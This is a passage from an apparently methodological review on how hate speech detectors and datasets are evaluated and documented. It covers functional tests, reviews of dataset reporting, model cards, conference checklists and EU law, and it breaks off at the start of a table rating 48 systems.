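The invented results below show why this helps. Each row covers 100 examples, and the last two columns show how many each detector classifies correctly.

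| Type of example | Correct answer | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack ("Norlanders disgust me") | Hateful | 100 | 100 |
| Attack with a slur | Hateful | 100 | 40 |
| Attack with disguised spelling ("N0rl@nders disgust me") | Hateful | 40 | 100 |
| Neutral mention ("My neighbours are Norlanders") | Not hateful | 100 | 40 |
| Criticism of hate ("Anyone who says 'Norlanders disgust me' should be ashamed") | Not hateful | 40 | 100 |

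Both detectors catch 240 of the 300 hateful examples and wrongly flag 60 of the 200 harmless ones, so both have an F1 of 0.80. Detector A would often silence people who object to abuse, while Detector B would often silence Norlanders who mention who they are. A platform might consider Detector B's mistakes much worse.

Edman and colleagues trained a model only on English and tested it on HateCheck in several languages. It did badly on slurs, which differ between languages, but was almost perfect on examples that were not hateful. A detector that never flagged anything would be perfect on those examples too, so readers need the results for hateful and harmless examples side by side. *HateModerate* reports both for each rule in a moderation policy, with one failure rate for posts that break the rule and another for posts that don't. This format would suit a language model that works from a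 written policy.

Functional tests can expose a detector's weaknesses, but a good result on them is weak evidence that the detector will work on a platform. In *HateDay*, detectors had an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of functional tests, compared with 9.4% on real tweets. Part of this gap arises because hate speech is much rarer in real tweets, and part because HateCheck's short, clear examples are easier to classify than real conversation.

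Results by target group can reveal weaknesses that the other tests miss. In Becker and colleagues' replication, Perspective had an overall F1 of 0.82. Among texts about gay people, it correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. Almost every other detector had the same problem, but Becker and colleagues did not find it in the original study's results. They concluded that their own thresholds had caused it, even though these were chosen to maximise F1. The subgroup AUC measures used in some model cards don't depend on a threshold, so they could not have shown this difference. A paper needs to report the error rates for each group at the threshold it recommends.

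### What to disclose

A paper that reports a detector's performance should include:

- The split rule: whether the team split by post, author, topic or date, with a list of the posts on each side if it can be shared. Any oversampling or learning of features should come after the split.
- Deduplication: how the team looked for exact and near copies, how many it removed, and whether it compared the training set with the test set. For a language model, the paper should add the training cutoff and the test data's release date.
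- Prevalence: the number of hateful and harmless posts in the test set, and how the team selected them.
- Threshold: its value, which posts the team used to choose it, and the true and false positive rates it produces.
- Variation across runs: the number of runs, the spread of their scores and confidence intervals. An average alone would hide the disagreements between runs that Gomez and colleagues found.
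- Results on outside data: at least one dataset from another team, and a random sample from the intended platform if possible.
- Errors by target group: both error rates for each group, with the number of posts behind them.
- Code: everything from the raw data to the final score, including the split and the calculation of F1. Arango and colleagues found the flaws in the two systems only because their developers had published the code.

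## What do published hate speech papers leave out?

Four recent reviews counted how many papers on hate speech datasets report their definitions, their annotators or an ethics review, and how many of the datasets are available to other people. The reviews cover the detectors trained on those datasets in less detail, so they offer little evidence on how often papers omit a threshold or an error rate.

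### What the reviews found

*Web(er) of Hate* (June 2025) covers 135 datasets in 36 languages, including datasets on offensive language and harassment as well as hate speech. Of these, 23 had no definition, 71 borrowed one from earlier work and 41 had their own. Seventy-eight had no demographic details about the annotators, and the rest mostly gave age, gender or language. Only three gave political leanings, although Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs were more strongly linked to their ratings than race was. For 69 datasets, it was unclear whether or how the team had checked the quality of the labels. Fourteen papers stated that an ethics committee had approved the research or exempted it from review. Another 27 discussed ethical matters such as anonymity without mentioning a review.

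*HatePRISM* (July 2025) examined 38 dataset papers in 20 languages, alongside national laws and platform rules. It favoured highly cited papers from well-known venues, which one might expect to be better documented than most. Even so, only 25 (66%) clearly defined hate speech. Six (16%) had checked their definition against national law, three referred to the rules of the platform their posts came from, and only one advised readers on how to use the data.

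Its figures also show that, of the 38 papers, 58% gave the annotators' language skills, 42% described a pilot round of labelling, 21% mentioned payment, 16% gave the annotators' race and one paper (3%) gave their religion. The figures list 68% as having "more than three" annotators, but the question was whether there were at least three, so this probably means three or more. The released questionnaire has 34 questions about datasets, and the paper gives totals for only about a third of them. It gives no totals for whether teams published their guidelines, reported annotator agreement or recruited annotators from the groups under attack.

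*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) covers far more work, with 341 papers and 492 datasets published up to March 2022. It found no mention of a specific target group for 178 datasets (36%) and an explicit data collection procedure for only 170 (34.6%). Religious groups were among the most common targets (32% of datasets), which makes the near-total lack of information about annotators' religion in *HatePRISM* more of a problem.

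*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (April 2025) covers 28 datasets with English posts, published between 2016 and 2023. The datasets are suitable for training detectors to give a post several labels at once, such as racist and sexist. The survey found both an annotator agreement figure and the statistic used to calculate it for 13 datasets, and a figure without a statistic for five more. The count of 13 seems generous because it apparently includes Davidson and colleagues' 92%, for which the survey gives the method only as "Given by CrowdFlower", the crowdsourcing platform they used.

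In one of these datasets, the Gab Hate Corpus (posts from the social network Gab), measured agreement between annotators depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Fleiss' kappa for calls to violence is 0.28, while a version of kappa that adjusts for prevalence is 0.97 for the same labels.

The survey also covers 24 papers on detectors and names six that used performance measures without properly explaining them. When posts can have several labels, a team can calculate F1 for each label and average the results, or add up the errors for all labels and calculate F1 once. The two methods can give quite different scores if some labels are rare.

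### Why the figures cannot be combined

The table shows the items that at least two of the reviews covered, with some percentages worked out from the counts.

| | *Web(er) of Hate* | *HatePRISM* | Yu and colleagues | Multi-label survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | 135 datasets | 38 papers | 492 datasets | 28 datasets |
| Latest data | February 2025 | One paper from 2023 | March 2022 | 2023 |
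| No definition of the main concept | 17% | 34% | No total | "Most", with no count |
| Annotators' language given | 24% | 58% | No total | No total |
| Payment of annotators | About eight papers | 21% (eight papers) | No total | No total |
| Dataset available | No total | No total | 51%, including on request | 57% openly, 29% behind a login |
| Posts from Twitter | 52% | Over 50% | 55% | 43% |

The reviews roughly agree about Twitter, probably because papers nearly always name their platform, which takes no interpretation to record. They disagree about definitions, where coders had to decide what counted as one. *Web(er) of Hate* looked for explicit statements of what the dataset's authors meant by hate speech or a related concept. *HatePRISM* looked for a clear definition of hate speech. The multi-label survey looked for a definition of the main concept and found that most papers defined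 only their individual labels. A paper that explains "racist" and "sexist" but not "hate speech" could meet one review's criterion and not another's.

At least six of the datasets in *HatePRISM* are also in the multi-label survey, including HateXplain and the dataset by Davidson and colleagues. Adding the first two counts would therefore count some datasets twice, and the result, 36 missing definitions out of 173 (21%), would describe neither sample.

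It also matters whether a review counts datasets or papers, because the percentages might be quite different. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 261 papers introduced one dataset each and the other 80 introduced 231 between them. Nearly half of the datasets therefore came from less than a quarter of the papers, and one badly written paper could count against several datasets.

The samples may also be missing some of the most poorly documented papers. The multi-label survey excluded work with too little documentation to show whether posts could have several labels. Yu and colleagues excluded papers whose abstracts did not mention a new dataset. Both rules are reasonable, but the remaining papers are probably somewhat better documented than the field as a whole.

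The two reviews differ even on the most common way of collecting posts. *Web(er) of Hate* found that 73 of its 135 datasets used keyword searches, more than any other method. Among the 170 datasets with an explicit procedure in the other review, the most common method was full or partial random sampling (57), followed by lists of terms (52). Davidson and colleagues searched for terms and then took a random sample of the results, so a reviewer could reasonably put their dataset in either group.

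### Not done, or not reported?

When a paper does not mention ethics review, the research may not have been reviewed, or its authors may not have reported the review. *Web(er) of Hate* makes this point explicitly and does not treat the omission as evidence of unethical work. Wong, by contrast, rated 48 systems and counted a principle as not met when evidence for it was missing.

Some omissions are easier to interpret than others. Comparing a definition of hate speech with national law takes effort and would strengthen a paper, so most teams that did it would probably mention it. The 84% of papers in *HatePRISM* that don't mention such a comparison probably describe work without one. But a team that used a crowdsourcing platform almost certainly paid its annotators, even if the paper never mentions money, because these platforms pay their workers.

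Annotator demographics are harder to judge, because a team that hired crowdworkers may never have asked about their age or politics, or may have asked and kept the answers private. The count of 69 datasets without clear quality checks also combines papers that give no information with papers whose information is too vague to classify.

A missing agreement figure can also have a good explanation. In the multi-label survey, one dataset had a single annotator, so there was no agreement to measure. Another team had two annotators and removed every post on which they disagreed. Both choices are open to criticism, but the papers disclosed them. A simple count of missing figures would group these teams with one that calculated kappa and forgot to publish it.

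For someone choosing a dataset, it often makes little difference whether a quality check was never done or just not reported, since neither offers reassurance. The difference matters much more when a review criticises a team's conduct. Writing to the authors can sometimes settle the question, as it did for Rahman and colleagues.

Outsiders can recover some missing facts from the data, for example by counting duplicates or estimating which groups the posts attack. Missing annotation guidelines are a more serious loss, because outsiders can't work out from the data what the annotators read before labelling.

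### The targets in the paper and the targets in the data

Yu and colleagues compared what papers say about target groups with the posts in the datasets. They use three terms:

- Conceptualised targets are the groups in the paper's definition of hate speech.
- Operationalised targets are the groups that the team took concrete steps to capture or identify, for example with search terms or labels.
- Detected targets are the groups that turn up in the finished dataset, whether or not the team planned to include them.

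Suppose a paper defines hate speech as attacks on people because of their ethnicity, religion or gender, but the team searches only for posts about Norlanders and gives annotators a label for anti-Norlander hate. Many of the posts attack politicians who defended Norlanders, and neither the definition nor the label covers political hate. A detector trained on these posts might learn to flag criticism of one political party.

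To see how often this happens, Yu and colleagues chose 15 widely cited datasets that were easy to obtain. Only three labelled exactly the groups they defined. Seven defined target groups but did not label them. Their annotators often read about the groups in the instructions but recorded only whether a post was hateful, perhaps because labelling the target costs more. Two went beyond their definitions. For example, Bretschneider and Peters set out to study hate against immigrants but added a category for politicians after finding many attacks on them. The last three covered general abuse or toxicity and specified no targets at any stage.

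Yu and colleagues detected targets by searching the hateful posts for words associated with 11 categories, such as gender, religion and political affiliation. In datasets with declared targets, individual undeclared categories accounted for 1% to 16% of hateful posts. The 16% appears to be for political targets in a 2017 dataset by Gao and Huang. These figures are for single categories, so the total for all undeclared categories in a dataset could be higher than 16%.

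The word list makes these numbers uncertain. Yu and colleagues checked it on 33 posts, three for each category, and it identified the right target in 21. They report an average precision of 68% across categories, but with equal numbers in each category it should be 21 out of 33, or 64%. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 47% to 78%. The list did particularly badly on age and body image. If about a third of its matches in Gao and Huang's dataset were wrong, the true political share would be nearer 10%, before counting any posts that the list missed.

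Nobody measured how many posts the word list missed, but 35% of hateful posts across the 15 datasets matched none of its categories. A post can attack a group without using a listed word, as the Norlander post about locking up bikes shows. A post can also mention a group without attacking it, so a match is weak evidence of whom the post targets.

Two of the datasets show how much the result depends on where the words and posts came from. The word list grew out of Hatebase, which also supplied the search terms for Davidson and colleagues' data, so a high match rate was almost guaranteed, and only 5% of their hateful tweets had no match. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the list found almost no attacks on religious or racial groups, although most of the original racist tweets are about Islam. The list may have missed them, or they may have disappeared from Twitter before anyone fetched that copy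 of the data. One user wrote nearly all the racist tweets, so losing that account could have removed most of the category.

The comparison between definitions and labels is more reliable than the 16% figure because it does not depend on the word list, though 15 hand-picked datasets are too few to represent the field. Yu and colleagues also observed that groups with their own labels or search methods tended to be better represented in the data, while groups that appeared only in the definition were often rare or missing. For someone looking for examples of anti-Norlander hate, a count of posts labelled as such is therefore a better guide than a definition that includes ethnic minorities.

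### Datasets that nobody can download

Of the 492 datasets, Yu and colleagues classed 251 as available because the paper gave a link or offered the data on request. When they tried to get the data, they couldn't access 21 datasets from 17 papers because the links were wrong or had expired. That left 230, or 47% of the total. They did this work in 2022, and more links may have broken since.

Most available datasets (62%) were on GitHub, where the owner can rename or delete a project at any time. Only 5% were on Zenodo or similar open archives, which are better for long-term storage.

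The multi-label survey found 16 of its 28 datasets openly online in 2024. Eight more, all from shared competitions, were behind a login or application form, and the survey did not test whether applicants could still get them. Three had apparently never been published. The text lists one as offline or behind a dead link, but the survey's table marks two links as outdated, including the one for a large 2018 Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues. The tweet identifiers and labels for that dataset are in a public GitHub repository, so a dead link in a paper may only mean that the data moved.

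Even a working link may lead only to tweet identifiers, so both reviews probably overstate how many datasets people can still use in full.

Some teams withhold data on purpose. *Web(er) of Hate* cites four papers whose authors withheld their datasets for fear of misuse, and three that set conditions on use. These decisions can be sound, but they make the written record more important because readers cannot inspect the posts. Teams can still publish the definition, guidelines and number of posts about each group while keeping the posts private.

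### Which gaps are narrowing?

Ethics reporting seems to be improving. *Web(er) of Hate* found that most of the newer papers address ethical issues at least partly, though its totals do not show how fast reporting changed.

Coverage of languages and target groups has also grown. In Yu and colleagues' sample, researchers from nine countries had produced datasets before 2017, and researchers from 59 countries had done so by 2022. Datasets also began to cover more target groups, although age, disability and social class remained rare. Researchers disagree about whether English has become less dominant. Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 75 datasets and found that it had, while *Web(er) of Hate* found that the share of English datasets was stable and suggested that different search methods might explain the disagreement.

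However, covering more languages and target groups does not necessarily mean better documentation. The totals for missing definitions, annotator demographics and quality checks combine all years, so they cannot show whether newer papers are better documented. *HatePRISM* is a poor guide to current practice because it includes only one paper from 2023 and none later. The obvious next step would be to break down the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* by year.

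### Should researchers share a definition?

The multi-label survey recommends that researchers use established definitions, create new ones only when absolutely necessary, and combine and extend existing sets of labels. Its main argument is that if "hateful" means different things in two datasets, researchers can't safely merge them or easily compare a detector's scores on the two. Poletto and other researchers made a similar case for shared frameworks and benchmarks in 2021.

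*Web(er) of Hate* takes the opposite view. It borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an "ideal type", a simplified model that a researcher builds to understand something complicated. Such a model emphasises some features and leaves out others, depending on the researcher's purpose and values. Earlier definitions of hate speech, for example, have overlooked antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often use coded language instead of slurs. A standard definition would also have gaps, and every dataset that used it would share them. Standards also go out of date. Meta and X have both changed their rules on transphobic speech. On this view, each team should choose a definition that suits its purpose and document the assumptions behind it.

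The objection about blind spots is convincing, but it does not justify 135 unrelated definitions. Many differences between datasets probably come more from habit than from a considered purpose. *HatePRISM* criticizes researchers for often reusing outdated definitions from earlier computer science papers, which suggests that they can be as careless when borrowing a definition as when inventing one.

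More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* already use an earlier definition, but this has not made them easy to combine. This is partly because they borrow from different places, and partly because a short definition leaves annotators a lot of freedom, as the experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed. If two teams used the same definition but wrote different guidelines, their labels could still differ considerably.

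In *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) review 140 publications and criticize earlier work for sharing datasets without definitions or annotation guidelines. They want a single platform that describes every dataset in the same way, so that researchers can find those with similar content and definitions. They cite their own earlier work, in which adding such datasets to the training data improved a detector for YouTube comments.

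One proposed format for describing hate speech datasets has 19 fields, including search keywords, the definition of hate speech, the annotation guidelines and the agreement statistic. It has no field for annotator demographics or ethics review, so it would leave two of the largest gaps unfilled. A common format is still a sound idea, because teams can use it without agreeing on what hate speech is.

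A shared definition makes most sense for benchmarks and competitions, where the aim is to compare detectors on the same task. Elsewhere, a team could start from an established definition, quote it in full and list every change with a reason. Readers would then know, for instance, whether a hateful joke counts as hate speech. Only 36% of the definitions in *Web(er) of Hate* refer to the speaker's intent, though intent could decide how to label the Norlander post.

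Some uses will always need their own definition of hate speech. Police and prosecutors have to follow national law, which differs between countries, and the multi-label survey found no English dataset designed around a legal framework. A team that builds one should follow the relevant statute, even if its labels match no other dataset's.

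## Do templates, checklists and laws get systems documented?

Templates have led to far more documents, and conference checklists have probably made papers somewhat more complete. European law has had little visible effect so far. The evidence that people use the documents is weak, and there is almost no evidence that the documents prevent harm. Most of the research covers models and datasets in general, so hate speech detectors may be better or worse documented than average.

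### More cards, but not fuller ones

Hugging Face offers a card template to everyone who uploads a model or dataset. Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that only 21,902 of the 55,280 models and 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on the site in July 2022 had a card with anything in it. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted the model cards again in October 2022, and Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted dataset cards in March 2023. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, made the most recent count. By September 2026 the site had about 3 million models and 1 million datasets.

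| Date and method | Models with a card | Datasets with a card |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022, without empty cards | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| October 2022 | 42.8% | Not counted |
| March 2023, without empty cards | Not counted | 30.9% |
| March 2023, with empty cards | Not counted | 58.2% |
| September 2026, with empty cards | 66.4% | 71.1% |

The increase is smaller than it looks, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues checked only whether a card file existed. In March 2023, 47% of the dataset card files were empty. If the same share is empty now, about 38% of datasets have a card with some content, up from 31% in 2023.

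The content of the cards may not have improved either. Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 model cards for sections by keyword and found a training section in 74.3%, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, which can hide errors about particular groups.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a program that converts a model's page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of details such as the model's licence, datasets and limitations. The program found limitations for 16.7% of the models, almost the same share as in 2022, and named datasets for 39.4%.

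These percentages are probably too low. The program found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although Oreamuno and colleagues found a heading for it in about half of the 378 model cards they read. Still, people download these models more than most, so their cards are probably better than average.

Headings can also be misleading. Of the model cards that Oreamuno and colleagues sampled, 52% had a heading for intended use, but 31% had the heading with nothing under it. Only one card discussed ethical considerations. Of the 321 dataset cards they read, 12% had information about the annotators and 18% about who produced the source data. These are two of the most important items for hate speech datasets. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a more recent analysis by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, in which only 3.5% described their source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and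 limitations.

Popular datasets tend to have more complete cards. Among datasets with cards, Yang and colleagues found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had cards with content in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the cards' text.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded general models with public weights in January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a card, and 75.2% had some safety information. The number of downloads did not predict how many safety-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using more of these terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Terms related to harmful bias appeared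 in the cards of 183 models (37%). However, counting terms doesn't separate test results from disclaimers, and Chae and colleagues complain that many cards include warnings about harmful content without describing any tests.

Smaller samples can make documentation look much more complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 model cards from a range of model types, about six times the share that Liang and colleagues found. Different definitions of an evaluation section may explain part of the difference, but the choice of cards probably matters too.

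In the study by Liang and colleagues, the environmental impact section became more common because training software generated text for it, in 542 of the 639 cards that had one. Over the same period, the share of cards with most other sections fell. Training software could also fill in other facts it already has, such as the seed, the data split and the model version, but it couldn't explain why a team chose its definition of hate speech or whom a false positive would harm.

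### Does a card attract users?

Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads in October 2022, although fewer than half of models had one. This does not show that cards attract users, because a large, well-funded team may produce both a better model and a better card, and some developers may write a card only after their model becomes popular.

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment to separate these explanations. They chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or had no more than 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

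In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the control group, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and a holiday should have reduced downloads for the control group too. More likely, downloads vary so much that a few models in a batch of 16 can change the average considerably. It remains unclear from this experiment whether cards increase downloads.

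Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's value, because a good card should deter some people from using the model. If a charity reads that a detector misses most insults aimed at Norlanders and chooses another one, the card has been useful even though it reduced the detector's downloads. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone read the new cards or chose a more suitable model because of them.

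### Conference checklists

Conferences can reject papers, so they can put more pressure on authors than a hosting site can. In 2020, conferences in natural language processing (NLP) began to require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with every submission. Authors had to state whether their paper included each item, such as a description of how they collected new data, but they did not have to include the items.

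Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 of these checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers for accepted papers with the results of an earlier study, in which researchers checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand. Eight of the ten items that both studies covered had become more common. The answers then changed little across the four conferences, which suggests that any improvement came early and then stalled.

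The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the later figures are the authors' own answers. At NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, 38.8% of submissions in 2019 claimed to provide code, but reviewers who checked put the figure at 27.7%. If NLP authors were equally optimistic, more than a quarter of their claims about code would be wrong.

Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would suggest. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors of all-"yes" papers ticked every box without checking.

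Authors could also leave out important information and still have their papers accepted. About 650 submissions (14% of those with new data) did not describe how the authors had collected the data. Some of these did not provide the data either, so reviewers had almost nothing to judge it by. Conferences still accepted 28.9% of the submissions that provided neither, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

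The current version, the Responsible NLP Research checklist, covers more. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main NLP conferences, uses it to ask authors whether they reported the full instructions to annotators, how they recruited and paid them, whether people consented, whether an ethics board approved the work, and who the annotators were. Reviews of hate speech datasets have found that papers often omit these details.

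The checklist is less helpful for detectors. Its questions cover the model's size, its settings and the variation in its results, but not the threshold, the prevalence of hate in the test set or the error rates for each target group. Researchers could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about a hate speech detector and still leave out the figures that a platform needs most.

ACL Rolling Review tightened its rules in December 2024 and may now reject a paper without review if its authors filled in the checklist badly, for example by answering "yes" to questions that do not apply. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The organisers encourage datasheets and model cards but do not require them.

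From the 2025 EMNLP conference onwards, accepted papers must include the completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Magnusson and colleagues had recommended publishing the checklists to make authors more accountable, and noted that the 2023 ACL conference was going to try it.

NeurIPS has a similar policy. It rejects papers that omit its checklist, but under its 2026 guidelines for reviewers of datasets and evaluations, answering "no" is not usually a reason to reject a paper. This gives authors less reason to lie, but it also lets them leave information out if they admit it.

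In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined the checklists that EMNLP published in 2025. In the 1,809 main-track papers, authors had to justify 2,074 "no" answers. About 45% of the justifications were blank or had at most ten words. 53% of authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work. Authors were less likely to answer "yes" to questions about human annotators than to questions about experiments, although some papers had no annotators.

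Length is a crude test of quality, because an answer as short as "We could not find the licence" can still answer the question. Contradictory answers are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 281 papers (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a more specific one that depended on it, such as saying they had documented data after saying they had not used or created any. The study's abstract gives 6%, but the count of 281 matches 15.5%.

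All these papers passed peer review after the stricter rule came in. The rule allows rejection when authors systematically fail to answer properly, so a blank or two may not be enough to reject a paper. Organisers also seem to have tolerated much carelessness. But because the answers are public, anyone can compare them with the paper.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe the parts of the Act most relevant to people who share models.

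| Obligation | Applies from | Would it cover a hate speech detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Probably not if the detector does only one task. It would cover a general language model that a platform uses as a detector |
| Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or AI-generated content | August 2026 | Not for flagging posts |
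| Technical documentation and data governance for high-risk systems | 2027 to 2028, after a postponement | Only if its use counts as high-risk, which seems unlikely for ordinary forum moderation |

The developer of a small classifier that only flags hate speech therefore seems to have no specific documentation duties under these provisions at present. If a platform replaces the classifier with a general language model, the company that developed that model must prepare technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses what the law calls a systemic risk.

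None of this would tell users how well the finished detector works, because the model's developer doesn't know which policy and prompt a platform will use and so can't report the resulting error rates. Laws require developers to disclose safety risks mainly for the largest models. Chae and colleagues give the thresholds as 10²⁵ training operations in the EU law and 10²⁶ in a similar California law, far more than anyone would use to train an ordinary hate speech classifier.

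The Act has had little visible effect on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards, including those for demonstration apps, and found only 1,394 that mentioned the Act in English. Of these, 1,129 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two long. Some developers claimed to comply, while others said users were responsible for compliance. The statements rarely explained how anyone had met the requirements.

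Developers can also comply without mentioning the law, so these numbers do not measure compliance. Some developers do seem confused about the rules, however. One card stated that its model was exempt because its training used too little computing power, but the threshold it cited comes from non-binding guidance, not from the Act.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, applies more directly to moderation. Article 15 requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. They must describe any automated tools they use and provide "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, very large platforms must report twice a year and give the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language. Reports must now follow a common template, and the first in that format were due in early 2026.

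A common template makes figures easier to find, but the figures are comparable only if platforms count the same errors. Suppose two platforms use the same detector, and it automatically removes 10,000 posts on each, including 1,000 harmless ones. One platform rechecks a random sample of removals and reports an error rate of about 10%. The other counts only the removals it reversed after an appeal. If 200 of the 1,000 affected users appeal and win, it reports 2%. The second rate is one-fifth of the first only because the platforms count errors differently.

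Both figures also leave out the hateful posts that the detector missed. If the 9,000 correct removals were only a quarter of all hateful posts, the detector would have missed 27,000, but neither error rate would change. A rate for all automated moderation may also combine hate speech with spam, which is probably easier to detect. To compare two platforms, a reader would need to know how each one found its errors, what total it divided them by, and which rules and languages the figure covers.

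### Who uses the documents, and do they prevent harm?

Researchers know more about reviewers than about other readers. In 2021, two NLP conferences asked reviewers whether authors' answers to the reproducibility checklist were useful. Magnusson and colleagues report that 17.0% found them very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. At NeurIPS in 2019, only 34% found a similar checklist useful, though reviewers there could also answer that they had not read it. These opinions do not show that the checklists led to better decisions.

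There is even less evidence about people who choose datasets and models. Yang and colleagues asked people to rate dataset cards and found that thorough descriptions of the content strongly influenced the ratings. They did not test whether better cards led to better dataset choices. On Hugging Face, anyone can open a public discussion about a model, so readers could report bad documentation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only 15 discussions that alleged a violation of the AI Act. One person had started ten of them, and in three of those, other users reported that person for spam.

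People do not always act on published information. Jigsaw warned users of Perspective that it retrained the models and could not announce every change, yet researchers kept comparing new scores with old ones.

The best evidence on harm concerns missing documentation. McMillan-Major and colleagues cite a study by Sambasivan and colleagues of machine learning projects in India, Africa and the United States. Poor documentation was one of the triggers in 20% of 53 cases where problems with data later caused others. Teams lost time, used the wrong data or had to abandon data. This suggests that good records could prevent some waste, but the study did not test whether adding them would. The harm also mostly affected the developers, not people like the author of the Norlander post.

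Laws may change developers' behaviour in ways that counting documents would not show. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a discussion in which the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion announced that it had retired two old versions, partly to prepare for the AI Act. If other developers do the same, the average quality of documentation could rise because poorly documented models disappear, even if nobody writes a better model card.

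A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether documentation helps people choose well, which downloads cannot show. Researchers could ask moderators to choose a detector for a particular forum, giving half of them full model cards and the other half short descriptions. They could then run the chosen detectors on labelled posts from that forum and compare the errors.

McMillan-Major and colleagues, who designed the Hugging Face dataset card, warn that authors may describe a known harm to justify their work instead of fixing the harm. They also warn that relying on an out-of-date card can cause harm, so they let other people edit the cards as new problems are found. This helps only if somebody makes the edits, and the card for Davidson and colleagues' dataset still had placeholder text in ten sections in 2024.

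Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want Hugging Face to check cards automatically and prompt developers to fill any gaps. That could work for a missing licence, but filler can easily pass an automatic check. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, 99.99% of the generated records had something in the description field, but only 0.22% had a meaningful description. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for checklist answers, which has the same weakness because authors with nothing to report could write a longer sentence.

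Chae and colleagues argue that cards cannot control how people use a model unless a legal agreement backs them. Only 21.2% of the models they studied came with an acceptable-use policy. Many had standard open-source licences such as MIT or Apache, which give users broad rights and allow few restrictions. If a developer writes in a card that nobody should delete posts automatically based on a detector's score, users may therefore have no legal obligation to comply. A custom licence could make the restriction binding, but developers have few ways to find out how people use a model after downloading it.

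The most practical improvement for conferences may be to check some of the checklist answers by hand. Magnusson and colleagues recommend combining authors' answers with manual audits of papers. For a paper on hate speech, an auditor could start with the annotators' instructions and the data split, since the checklist already includes questions about where to find both.

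## What happened when 48 hate speech systems were rated against eight principles?

In 2024, Wong rated 48 hate speech detection systems against eight ethical principles. This is harder than counting disclosures, as some reviews do, because it requires judging whether a disclosure is good enough. Policymakers and charities seem to make little use of research on hate speech detection, and Wong suspected that this was partly because researchers lacked an ethical framework. Rating existing systems against such a framework would show where they fell short.

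Most systems scored well on reliability, but none fully met the principle of accountability. An appendix gives every score, so readers can see how the totals were calculated. Some conclusions are well supported, but others depend on unusual choices about what counts as evidence.

### The sample and the principles

The sample comes from the review by Jahan and Oussalah, who found 69 datasets in 21 languages and listed 51 of them in the tables of their 2021 preprint. Wong used 48 of the 51, leaving out one on online harassment, which Jahan and Oussalah had marked as unavailable, and two on cyberbullying in online games. Wong does not explain the omissions. The associated publications date from 2016 to 2020. Wong counted each dataset as a system and did not examine the classifiers trained on them.

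Behera, Bala and colleagues (2022) drew up the eight principles in *Responsible natural language processing*, using data from 15 people in senior positions in various industries. They recruited these people by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest further participants. Their framework is for businesses that use language technology, and several of its principles make most sense for a product in use. Wong acknowledges that the framework covers whole systems, not just training data.

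For each principle, a system received 0 for no evidence ("not met"), 1 for some evidence ("partially met") or 2 for good evidence ("met"). The evidence came only from publications, including some preprints, and public data repositories.

| Principle | What Wong looked for | Met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
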